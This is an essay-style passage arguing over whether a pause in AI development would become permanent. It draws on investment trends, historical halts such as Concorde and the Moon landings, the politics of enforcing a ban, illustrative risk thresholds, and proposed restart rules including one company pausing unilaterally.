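On this view, the only two fundamental drivers of AI progress are Moore's law (the long-run improvement in chips) and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of investors, who are easily frightened. Once stopped, it would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. As evidence, wolajacy cites a graph on which progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for investment.

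The graph supports the claim that investment pays for progress, but it isn't evidence that a pause would last. The rest of the argument implies a long delay, not a permanent end. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by 49% each year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take about 17 years with a constant budget, or about 23 if the budget fell by 90%. At the recent fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, it would take a little over four. The argument also leaves out better algorithms, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains, although investment pays for much of that research too.

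A 13-year delay would still matter a great deal to people alive now. About 28% of them would die during it at the death rate Bostrom uses, or 9% at Carlsmith's lower rate. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival would mind the delay much less.

Katja Grace had taken the opposite view earlier that month in *Live disagreements with people around me*. Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable. Grace compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the fire when you are burning, in case you can never get warm again. Grace also thinks it odd to make huge sacrifices now because one doesn't trust future people to restart development. These are quickly written, common-sense points, and Grace offers no data for them.

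Some halted technologies have resumed and others have not. AI research funding fell in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered each time. The 1974 suspension of DNA experiments was short. But nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and airlines have not flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Moon landings and Concorde were very expensive and had few paying customers, whereas more than a billion people use AI, so a pause only on training probably would not end investment completely.

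The better argument for permanence is political. If there is a 30% chance each decade that governments will lift a ban, it has about a 3% chance of lasting a century. If they enforce it with AI surveillance and punish anyone who argues for lifting it, the chance of it ending might be only 1% each decade, which would give it a 90% chance of lasting a century. Grace's point that forever is a long time is convincing for the first kind of ban but much weaker for the second, because future people might want to restart development and be unable to.

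The acceptable risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on how much the pause reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and a pause would halve it. If never building superintelligence would be as bad as a catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if it has less than about a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If a world without superintelligence is half as good as one where superintelligence goes well, the limit rises to about 11%. If the pause instead cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the limit would be about 44% under the first assumption and 100% under the second. So people who think AI is very dangerous can support a pause even if it might well be permanent, while those who think it is moderately dangerous need to know how the pause would end.

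Part of the answer is to decide in advance how development would restart. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) supports a pause in which one leading company stops its capabilities research and resumes training if others don't follow. The company would move its staff to alignment and products, so it would keep its income and the people it needs to start again. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing its rivals, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

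This restart rule applies only if rivals carry on. If they all stop, the pause would need a different rule for ending. To keep it from becoming permanent, governments could make it expire unless they vote to renew it, but it might then end before the safety work is finished. They could also tie its end to a safety milestone, but the pause could become permanent if nobody ever agrees that developers have reached it.
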